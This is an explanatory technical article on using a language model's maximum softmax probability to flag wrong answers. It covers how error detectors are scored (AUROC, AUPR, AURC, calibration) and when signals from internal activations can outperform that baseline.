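# Maximum softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting wrong answers, and how it compares with signals from inside the model

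## Maximum softmax confidence and how an error detector is scored

Maximum softmax confidence is the largest probability that a model gives to any possible answer. Researchers and engineers use it to guess which answers are wrong. For example, they might accept an answer with a probability of 0.98 and check one with 0.41. It takes no extra computation, because the model already calculates it when producing an answer, and it has become the baseline that other error detectors have to beat. On some tests it separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while a score computed from the model's internal activations does much better. On other tests the baseline does better. Researchers disagree about whether the internal scores measure something separate or only the same confidence at another place in the network.

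### From logits to a confidence score

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score, the logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$. Take a question with four options and logits of 3.0 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The exponentials are 20.09, 4.48, 1.65 and 1, with a sum of 27.22, so the probabilities come out at 0.74, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. The model answers A, and its max-softmax confidence is 0.74. (Many papers write "maximum softmax probability", or MSP, for the same thing.)

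The confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four changes nothing. Because the exponential grows fast, modest changes in the gaps can change the confidence a lot. Raising A's logit from 3 to 4 increases the confidence from 0.74 to 0.88. Doubling all four original logits increases it from 0.74 to 0.94, although the order of the options stays the same.

Entropy and energy, like max-softmax confidence, are output-side signals, meaning scores that use only the final logits or probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options. Energy, in its simplest form, is $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) covers it among the methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. The logarithm of max-softmax confidence equals the top logit plus the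 energy (in the example, 3 − 3.30 = −0.30, the logarithm of 0.74). Unlike the softmax, energy changes when every logit rises by 10, so it keeps some information that the softmax discards.

### The 2016 rule and its uses

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is the standard reference for the baseline. Its rule is to flag an answer as probably wrong when the model's top probability is low. The paper also applies this rule to detecting inputs unlike the training data. The idea of refusing to answer below some probability is older. It is known as Chow's rule, after work from 1970 on pattern recognition, and it is the best possible rule if the probabilities are the true ones.

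Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on images and text, split the test answers into right and wrong, and measured how often a right answer had a higher top probability than a wrong one. The figure was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% and 87% for two sets of small photographs, and 82% for the sentiment of film reviews. They also warned against reading the top probability as the chance that an answer is right. It still averaged 86% for wrong answers about digits and 91% for images of random noise. The top probability can still help detect errors, because it only has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones often enough to separate the two groups.

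In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an early alternative to maximum softmax confidence by training an extra component on the classifier's internal representations. They tested it on speech with added background noise and on speech in another language, where it raised the average separation from 80% to 97%. Those tests measured how well it detected unusual inputs, not wrong answers.

Someone has to pick a confidence threshold and decide what happens below it. The model may abstain. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave chat models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. Twenty labelled questions were enough to set a threshold that improved the scores substantially. The model may also defer to a person. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware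 Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the top class probability to decide which predictions to defer. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, study a third option, in which a small model answers the easy questions and passes those where its confidence is low to a larger model.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that escalating a question from a small model to a large one helps only when the small model fails and the large one succeeds. Both fail on the hardest questions, so a score that ranks the small model's errors perfectly can still lead to escalating questions that the large model also gets wrong.

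### What the rule becomes in a language model

An image classifier produces one distribution over one list of classes, whereas a language model produces a new distribution at every step, over a vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), and an answer may run to many tokens. To apply the 2016 rule to a language model, researchers therefore have to choose a position, a set of tokens and, for longer answers, a way to combine the values from different steps.

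Multiple-choice questions come closest to the original setting, since the answer is a single letter. Plaut and colleagues let the model write its reply, searched the text for the first option letter ("A.", "B." and so on), and recorded the top probability over the whole vocabulary at that letter. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) applied the softmax only to the logits of the option letters, at the last position of the prompt. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise restricted the probabilities to the four letters and rescaled them to add up to 1.

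Rescaling can change the confidence substantially. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.10 on the other three letters together, and the remaining 0.60 on opening words such as "The". Dividing A's raw probability by the four letters' total of 0.40 raises it from 0.30 to 0.75. That total varies between questions, so the raw and rescaled versions can rank the same questions differently. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) note in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that papers commonly report both versions under one name. They compared the two over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, using expected calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed accuracy. Switching versions changed that error by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

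For open questions with short answers, one can measure confidence at the first token of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. They reason that this token often commits the model to a particular name or entity. Their score is one minus the scaled entropy of the hundred most likely tokens, rather than the maximum probability.

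A first-token score can mislead because the first token may not express the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scoring heavily misrepresents what instruction-tuned models go on to write. The mismatch differs greatly between models. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scores 30.2% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model scores 53.2% and 53.6%. Gemma's first token and text therefore disagree on at least a fifth of the questions, and on those questions the confidence score applies to an answer the model did not give. The problem is worse when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Karmakar and Chatterjee observe that neither of their first-token scores measures the probability of the final answer line after a chain of thought.

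With longer answers the token probabilities need pooling. Gupta and colleagues define a sum of log-probabilities (the logarithm of the product), an average of log-probabilities, and a family of quantiles that includes the lowest token probability. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses yet another version, the mean of the highest probability at each position. Take one answer with four tokens at 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95, and another with two tokens at 0.60 each, where every token was the likeliest at its position:

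| Score | Four-token answer | Two-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Averaged log-probability, turned back into a probability | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the highest probabilities | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Two of the scores rank the longer answer first and two rank the shorter one first. Gupta and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the sum makes long answers look doubtful whatever their quality, and the average tends to overcorrect and make short ones look doubtful. Both can also hide a single uncertain token among many predictable ones, which matters if that token is the name the question asked for and the rest is grammar.

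The abbreviation "MSP" is also ambiguous. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses it for maximum *sequence* probability, the product in the first row of the table, rather than maximum softmax probability. A claim that a method beats MSP therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these numbers it beat.

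### Scoring a detector

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose there are three right answers and two wrong ones, which make six pairs. If the only pair out of order is a right answer at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.7, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would leave it at 0.83. It is also the same whether the detector is used to find errors or right answers.

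Unlike the AUROC, **AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on whether errors or right answers are the target. If errors are the target, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. When the five answers are flagged from the lowest confidence upwards, the first flag is an error (precision 1) and so is the third (precision 2/3). The average of these two precisions, a common way to compute the area, is 0.83, which equals the AUROC here only by coincidence. A random ranking scores roughly the share of the target class, here 0.4. With right answers as the target, the same confidences score 0.92 against a chance level of 0.6. On the easier of their two photograph sets, Hendrycks and Gimpel got 43% with errors as the target and 100% with right answers. Chance was 5% in the first case and 95% in the second,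 so the higher figure does not show better detection.

**The false positive rate at 95% detection** is the share of right answers a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. A random score would flag 95% of the right answers too, so chance is 95% and lower is better. In the example, catching both errors means flagging every answer that scores 0.7 or lower, which includes one of the three right answers, so the rate is 33%. The measure is most common in work on unfamiliar inputs. Salehi and colleagues cite a case where the rate for the max-softmax baseline rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of image classes grew from 50 to 1,000.

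**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, applies to a system that drops its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers it keeps, and risk is the error rate among those. Keeping one, two, three, four and then all five answers, from the most confident down, gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, 0.197, is the AURC, and lower is better. A random ranking has the same expected risk at every coverage, so its expected AURC is the overall error rate, 0.4. A perfect ranking still scores 0.13, because keeping more than three of these answers means keeping a wrong one. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the perfect ranking's score to get an "excess" AURC, which is 0.067 for the five answers.

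AURC is easy to misread because its chance level is the model's error rate. A model with 5% errors and a random confidence score has an AURC of 0.05, well below the 0.13 of a perfect ranking in the example. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also notes that AURC depends on the base error rate as well as on the ranking. AURC is therefore a fair way to compare two scores on the same answers, but a poor way to compare scores across models. Studies also compute it differently. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, averages over random orders within groups of tied scores, while the Pap smear study uses the trapezoidal rule and divides by the width of its coverage grid.

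Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make the more basic objection that AURC gives too much weight to errors at high confidence. If five answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.457 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.04, a ratio of more than eleven to one. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of answers instead of the number accepted, which lowers the ratio to five to one. On five of their six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the confidence scores they compared. A method's lead in AURC can therefore depend on a few errors at the highest confidence.

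### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. None of these four measures checks calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which Karmakar and Chatterjee used. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is a separate property, defined as how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

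Calibration and AUROC can each be perfect when the other is poor. If all five answers in the example had a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error would be zero, because three of the five are right, but all six pairs would be ties and the AUROC would be 0.5. Eusebi and colleagues use this case, where a constant score equals the accuracy, to explain why they report AURC and not calibration error. Plaut and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model with a confidence of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong is very poorly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1. The 2016 digit classifier was a milder, real example of this, with an average confidence of 86% on its errors and an AUROC of 97%.

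Calibration is useful in its own right because it lets a system set a confidence threshold without labelled data. If the probabilities are calibrated, a system that answers only above 0.95 will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. Hao and colleagues cut the calibration error of a Llama model on MMLU from 0.183 to 0.090 with Platt scaling, which passes a single score through a fitted S-shaped curve. Because the curve always rises, it keeps the scores in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged. They claim that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, also leaves the AUROC unchanged. With more than two options this is only approximately true, because the change in the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options.

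Rescaling of this kind doesn't help detect confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives about as much probability as its right ones. If most of a model's errors are confident, the AUROC of max-softmax confidence is near 0.5, however well calibrated the confidences are. Gabriel and Wang say their own first-token score has this limit, and they recommend retrieval, outside verification or human review where such errors are dangerous.

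### Signals from inside the model

An error detector can also use the computation before the logits. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention adds information from the token's own and earlier positions, and then a small network, the MLP, adds the result of a computation on that position alone. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits. Every output-side signal at that position is therefore a function of the last vector, while an internal signal can use any layer, any position or the attention pattern.

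The most common tool for reading such a signal is the linear probe. It takes a vector of activations $h$, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. The weights come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. Eusebi and colleagues, for example, record what each layer's MLP adds at the last prompt position and treat the running total across layers as a path. They describe the path with eleven geometric features, such as how sharply it turns and whether a layer's contribution opposes the running total, and feed these to a probe along with the max-softmax confidence. They fit the probe on 65% of the questions, choose its settings on another 15% and test it on the remaining 20%. With 10,000 questions per dataset, fitting the probe and choosing its settings takes about 8,000 marked answers, while max-softmax confidence uses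 none.

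## Why the baseline can rank answers well or not at all

If a model's output probabilities were the true ones, no internal signal could rank its errors better than max-softmax confidence. Real models' probabilities differ from the true ones in several ways, and only some of these differences make the ranking worse.

### The best possible score

Chow's rule rejects an answer when the largest probability falls below a threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, explain that if the probabilities are exact, the largest one is the chance that the chosen answer is right, so the rule rejects the answers most likely to be wrong. Designers can set the threshold to penalize each rejection, cap the error rate among accepted answers, or fix the share of answers to accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies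 for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three goals lead to the same strategy.

The argument also applies to AUROC. Take two questions on which the model's chances of being right are 0.9 and 0.5. AUROC only counts pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The first answer is right and the second wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so ranking the first answer higher is more likely to be correct. For any two chances $a$ and $b$, the difference between these probabilities is $a(1-b) - b(1-a) = a - b$, so the answer with the better chance should always rank higher. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, conclude that the best score is the true chance or any strictly increasing function of it. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*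 (2020) proves the same result differently, by showing that the true chance is the best score at every false-alarm rate and therefore for the whole area under the curve.

The best score may still be a poor one. Write $\eta$ and $\eta'$ for the chances of a right answer on two questions drawn at random, and $p$ for the model's overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{best AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E|\eta - \eta'|}{4\,p(1-p)}$$

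where $E|\eta - \eta'|$ is the average difference between the two chances. Suppose the chance is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. The accuracy is 0.7, and two random questions differ by 0.4 half the time, which makes the average difference 0.2. The best AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2/0.84, or 0.74, and no score of the question can exceed it. If the chance is 0.7 on every question, the average difference is zero and the best AUROC is 0.5. Here the score is not to blame, because the questions are all equally hard and there is nothing to rank.

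In principle, one could check whether a low AUROC comes from the questions by estimating the best AUROC achievable on them. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, make this estimate from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. For error detection, a soft label could be the share of annotators who accept the model's answer. But a precise estimate requires a lot of data. With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, their guarantee only places the estimate within 0.13 of the true value (with 95% probability), even when the soft labels are exact.

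### When an internal signal does better

Unless the model adds randomness as it runs, its activations are a function of the input, so the result also applies to internal signals. If an internal signal has a higher AUROC than max-softmax confidence, and the gap isn't sampling noise, the output probabilities are not the true chances.

For a question with a settled answer, such as the year of a treaty, the true probability of each option is 0 or 1. A model that output these probabilities would never get such a question wrong, so a single error on a factual benchmark proves that its outputs are not the true probabilities, even without an internal signal to compare against. If an internal signal detects wrong answers better than the baseline does, this also shows that some of the missing information can be recovered from the activations.

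In the example above, suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.7 to every question, although its real chance of being right is 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, while a signal that separates the two halves reaches 0.74. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, contains a general formula for this kind of loss. The formula replaces each input's true chance with the average over all inputs that have the same score, then measures how much the average difference between inputs shrinks. In the example, that difference shrinks from 0.2 to zero, which removes the full 0.24 of AUROC above 0.5.

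A stricter standard, multicalibration, rules this case out by requiring confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of questions as well as overall. A confidence of 0.7 fails it here because it is too low for one half and too high for the other. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) summarises a finding from *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) that a separately trained predictor of a model's errors can beat the model's own confidence only where multicalibration fails.

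A separately trained probe can beat max-softmax confidence even if nothing inside the model assesses whether an answer is right. For example, a probe trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong may have learned that the model does badly on questions about tax law. It can then predict errors on those questions even if the activations reveal only the topic.

### Miscalibration mostly leaves the order alone

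If a model's confidence is distorted but still always rises with the true chance that its answer is correct, the AUROC is unchanged, just as it is under Platt scaling. For example, suppose the model's confidence is the square root of the true chance, so 0.49 becomes 0.70 and 0.81 becomes 0.90. The model is overconfident on every uncertain question, but its confidence ranks the answers as well as the true chances would.

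*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that one of the systems it tested, Microsoft-Decision-1, was markedly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.331, but still had an AUROC of 0.811.

The ranking gets worse when the distortion differs from question to question. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.2 too high when it answers A and accurate when it answers anything else. An A answer reported at 0.8 then has a 0.6 chance of being right, but it ranks above a B answer reported at 0.7. Fumera and colleagues address this by giving each class its own threshold. They used optical and radar measurements to classify patches of English farmland into five types, such as potatoes and stubble. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to compare the rules.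 Five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit such data better than one, so the experiment is weak evidence that separate thresholds would help on new data.

Temperature scaling lies between these cases. Dividing every logit by the same number $T$ never changes which option comes first, but with three or more options it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Here is an example:

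| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −9 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The reason is clearer if one writes the confidence in terms of the gaps $g_j$ between the top logit and each of the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

With two options there is only one gap between logits, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. With more options, the temperature determines how much each gap affects confidence. At low temperatures the closest rival has the most effect. This favours the question with logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2, because its closest rival is 1.8 behind, compared with 1 for the other question. At high temperatures the ranking depends on the average gap, which favours the other question because its logit of −9 is so far behind. The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 1.15, so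 even a small temperature correction can change it.

A pair of questions that swaps order at a temperature of 1.15 stays swapped at 1.5, 2 and 3, so the number of swapped pairs depends on how many cross anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature. Rabanser and Papernot, who give a similar example, argue that swaps are very rare because two questions have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't limit how many pairs cross within the range. The measured effect of temperature scaling on ranking varies. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on a set of small photographs, it improved calibration and left the excess AURC largely unchanged. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that it usually improved AUROC across 523 image classifiers. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), dividing the logits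 by about 15 lowered the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of that drop came before a temperature of 10, after which the AUROC levelled off. The formula predicts this plateau, because at high temperatures the ranking settles into the order of the average gaps.

These changes are all too small to turn a good ranking into a random one. The AUROC will be near 0.5 only if the right and wrong answers already had nearly the same confidences.

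### Confident errors

Errors made with high confidence are the most direct cause of poor ranking. Suppose a model's right answers have a confidence of 0.95 in 80% of cases and 0.6 in the other 20%. Its wrong answers are either "unsure" errors, where the model does not clearly favour one answer, or "misconception" errors, where it has learned something false as firmly as it learned the truth elsewhere. Unsure errors have a confidence of 0.95 in 20% of cases and 0.6 in 80%. Misconception errors have the same confidence distribution as right answers.

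Compare a random right answer with a random unsure error. The right answer has the higher confidence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, half of which counts, so the AUROC is 0.80. Against a misconception error it is 0.5, because the two distributions are identical. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If $u$ is the share of unsure errors, then

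$$\text{AUROC} = 0.8u + 0.5(1-u) = 0.5 + 0.3u$$

An idealised internal signal might flag every misconception error, never flag a right answer, and carry no information about unsure errors. Its AUROC would be 1 on misconceptions and 0.5 on unsure errors, or $1 - 0.5u$ overall.

| Share of unsure errors | Max-softmax confidence | Signal that detects only misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
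| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same model and the same two scores thus give opposite results on different sets of questions. The baseline does better than the other score when the model is unsure on more than 62.5% of its errors, and worse below that. The baseline could be near chance on a benchmark full of popular myths but look strong on one of obscure facts, where the model has no firm belief. Researchers who select high-confidence errors push the baseline's performance towards 0.5 by construction. Training can also shift these figures by flattening or sharpening the output distribution.

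Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking here. With 20% unsure errors and an overall accuracy of 70%, 73% of the answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right, compared with 59% of those with a confidence of 0.6. Relabeling the two confidences as 0.73 and 0.59 makes them perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC stays at 0.56. Rejecting every answer in the lower group discards 24% of all answers and raises the accuracy only from 70% to 73%.

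The AUROC can also fall below 0.5. If every misconception error had a confidence of 0.95, the AUROC against those errors would be 0.40, because a fifth of the right answers would rank below them and the rest would tie with them.

### Comparing candidates is not testing them

The softmax can give a misconception high confidence because it divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates according to their relative logits, whether or not any of them is true. If all four options of a question are wrong and one has a logit 3 above each of the others, its confidence is 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the softmax approximates a function that gives all the probability to the largest logit, so evenly spread probabilities are uncommon even for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

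Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. With two options, logits of 5 and 3 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy scores of the two pairs differ, at −5.13 and −12.13. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed replacing max-softmax confidence with energy, compares a familiar image with one from an unfamiliar dataset. Their softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

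The illustration concerns unfamiliar inputs, which are a different problem from wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives the formula that links max-softmax confidence to energy and presents it as a proof that energy works better. The formula identifies what the softmax discards, but it doesn't establish that the discarded part predicts errors. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Nothing in that objective directly ties the overall size of the logits to being right. Whether energy helps therefore has to be tested, and the experiments on reasoning steps include measurements of this.

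### Scoring the wrong thing

The score may be low even when a model strongly favours one answer, because the probability can be split between different wordings. Suppose a model replies to an open question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.35), "The capital is Paris" (0.30) or "It is Paris" (0.25). Together these replies have a probability of 0.90, but the highest single probability is 0.35. On another question, the model gives 0.60 to a wrong year that it would write in only one way. A score based on the most likely wording ranks the wrong year above Paris. If right and wrong answers vary in wording to the same degree, this adds noise and pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. If right answers vary more, the AUROC can drop below 0.5. Eusebi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly to remove this variation.

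In a long answer, the error may also occur at a different token from the one used for the score. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398, so the total is 398", when the correct product is 408. The second 398 copies the first, so its probability may be close to 1 whether or not the multiplication was right. Any uncertainty about the product would have appeared at the first 398. Across many such problems, a score from the final number could be near 1 for almost every answer and fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the earlier tokens held a useful signal.

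### Ties and small samples

Rounding can also make confidences near 1 indistinguishable. If software stores probabilities in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, no value exists between about 0.996 and 1, and anything above roughly 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. With two options, the top one's confidence rounds to 1 when its logit leads by a little over 6. If 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones round to 1, the AUROC must be between 0.495 and 0.505, even if it was 0.9 before rounding. The gap between the top two logits can still separate right answers from wrong ones if the software kept the logits at higher precision.

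Some calibration methods create ties by design. Histogram binning replaces all confidences within a range with a single value, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide which answers to accept. Models that give round numbers also produce ties. In the rheumatology tests, several systems, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, often gave probabilities that fell exactly on the edge of a calibration bin.

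Those two GPT-6 models also made too few mistakes on one test set for researchers to assess their ranking. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* gives no AUROC where a model had fewer than five right or five wrong answers. With five errors and many right answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.13 around 0.5, so a measured 0.6 or 0.4 would mean little. With 100 errors, the standard error falls to about 0.03. More accurate models make fewer errors, so researchers need more questions to tell a weak ranking from an unlucky sample.

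### Subgroups that cancel out

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones within each subject but fail to do so over all subjects together. In the simplest case, two subjects of equal size and accuracy have opposite trends. Right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7 in the first subject, and the figures are reversed in the second. The AUROC is 1 in the first subject, 0 in the second, and 0.5 over both.

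Opposite trends aren't even necessary. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects:

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10, at confidence 0.95 | 90, at confidence 0.90 |
| Easy | 90, at confidence 0.70 | 10, at confidence 0.60 |

Within each subject, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1 for both subjects. Over all 200 questions, the AUROC is 0.19, because most right answers come from the easy subject and most wrong ones from the hard subject, where the model is more confident.

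Real differences between subgroups can be large, though published evidence more often concerns calibration than ranking. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that sort user requests by intent. For one model, the calibration error in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the measure tends to be too high for small groups. The AUROCs were between 0.80 and 0.96, so the ranking was still well above chance despite the uneven calibration.

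In the example with a hard and an easy subject, a signal that only identified the subject would have an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.19 for max-softmax confidence, even though it contains no information about individual answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a related case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and determines the chance of a right answer. A score based only on difficulty does well there on both calibration and discrimination. The formula for the best AUROC gives 0.83 for such a score.

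## What it means to call an internal signal mechanistically distinct

A score that only identifies a question's subject can beat max-softmax confidence by a wide margin, so winning a comparison reveals little about where a signal comes from. Researchers who say that an internal signal is distinct from confidence may mean any of four things:

1. Better ranking: the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than max-softmax confidence does.
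2. Added information: the signal still helps to separate right answers from wrong ones when the confidence is already available.
3. Beyond the final layer: a predictor trained on the final layer's activations cannot recover what the signal adds.
4. Separate process: different computations produce the signal and the confidence, so changing one computation leaves the other's result in place.

The list runs from the weakest claim about the model's workings to the strongest, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, two good thermometers in the same room are separate devices, and one keeps working if the other breaks, but the second reading adds almost no information to the first.

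### A better ranking can come from the same logits

In the temperature scaling example, a question with the logits 3, 2 and −9 had slightly lower confidence than one with 3, 1.2 and 1.2, until dividing the logits by 3 reversed the order. If every right answer has the first set of logits and every wrong answer the second, this rescaling raises the AUROC from 0 to 1. A probe on the final layer could learn something close to the rescaled score, and it would then outperform the baseline by the largest possible margin while using the same three logits.

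A signal can even achieve a higher AUROC than the confidence just by reordering the confidence values. Suppose a third of the answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 60% of the time, a third have 0.80 and are right 90% of the time, and a third have 0.50 and are right 30% of the time. This could happen if the model assigns very high confidence to its misconceptions. The confidence has an AUROC of 0.64. A signal that ranks the 0.80 group first, then the 0.95 group, then the 0.50 group has an AUROC of 0.78, but it adds no information because the confidence alone determines it.

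An internal signal can also be worth having when its AUROC is lower than that of max-softmax confidence. In the earlier example, the model is unsure when it makes some of its errors, the rest are misconceptions, and the internal signal detects only the misconceptions. If the model is unsure on 80% of its errors, max-softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.74 and the internal signal has 0.60. Flagging the misconceptions first and ranking everything else by confidence raises the AUROC to 0.84.

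*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for probes that predict grammatical properties. The usual method trains one probe on the model's activations and another on a baseline, such as the word without its context, and subtracts the two scores. A representation that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would score below the baseline, since most words are unambiguous. Hewitt and colleagues instead compare a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the activations together. With the usual method, part-of-speech information in the language model RoBERTa appeared to fade in the later layers. Their method showed that only the information already available from the word itself was fading, while the information from context lasted into deeper layers.

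### Why "the activations contain more information" is nearly empty

One argument for internal signals is that the activations contain more information about errors than the output does. In the ordinary sense of information, this is close to a truism. The logits are $Wh$, where $h$, the final hidden state, is the last residual stream vector after normalisation and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Any predictor $g$ that works from the logits is therefore also a predictor that works from $h$, because one can compute $Wh$ first and then apply $g$. For any measure of prediction error $L$,

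$$\min_f L\big(f(h)\big) \;\le\; \min_g L\big(g(Wh)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over all possible functions. The best predictor from the final hidden state can never be worse than the best predictor from the logits, even in a model that has no way of assessing its answers. The same holds for an earlier layer if one takes its activations at every position, since the later layers compute everything from those. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the general rule, the data processing inequality: no computation on some data can increase its mutual information with anything else.

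The final hidden state may not even contain more than the full output. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show how to get from one back to the other. For two tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

where $w_i$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to token $i$. Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation in $h$. Recovering a hidden state of 4,600 numbers, the estimated size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, takes 4,600 independent equations, and that model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. With exact probabilities, the full distribution normally determines $h$, and so it also determines the energy, which the softmax does discard when there are only four options. The big loss comes from keeping a single number, the largest probability. To show how much the distribution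 holds, Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct hidden prompts from it. From one step of Llama 2 Chat's output, the network recovered 24% of the prompts word for word.

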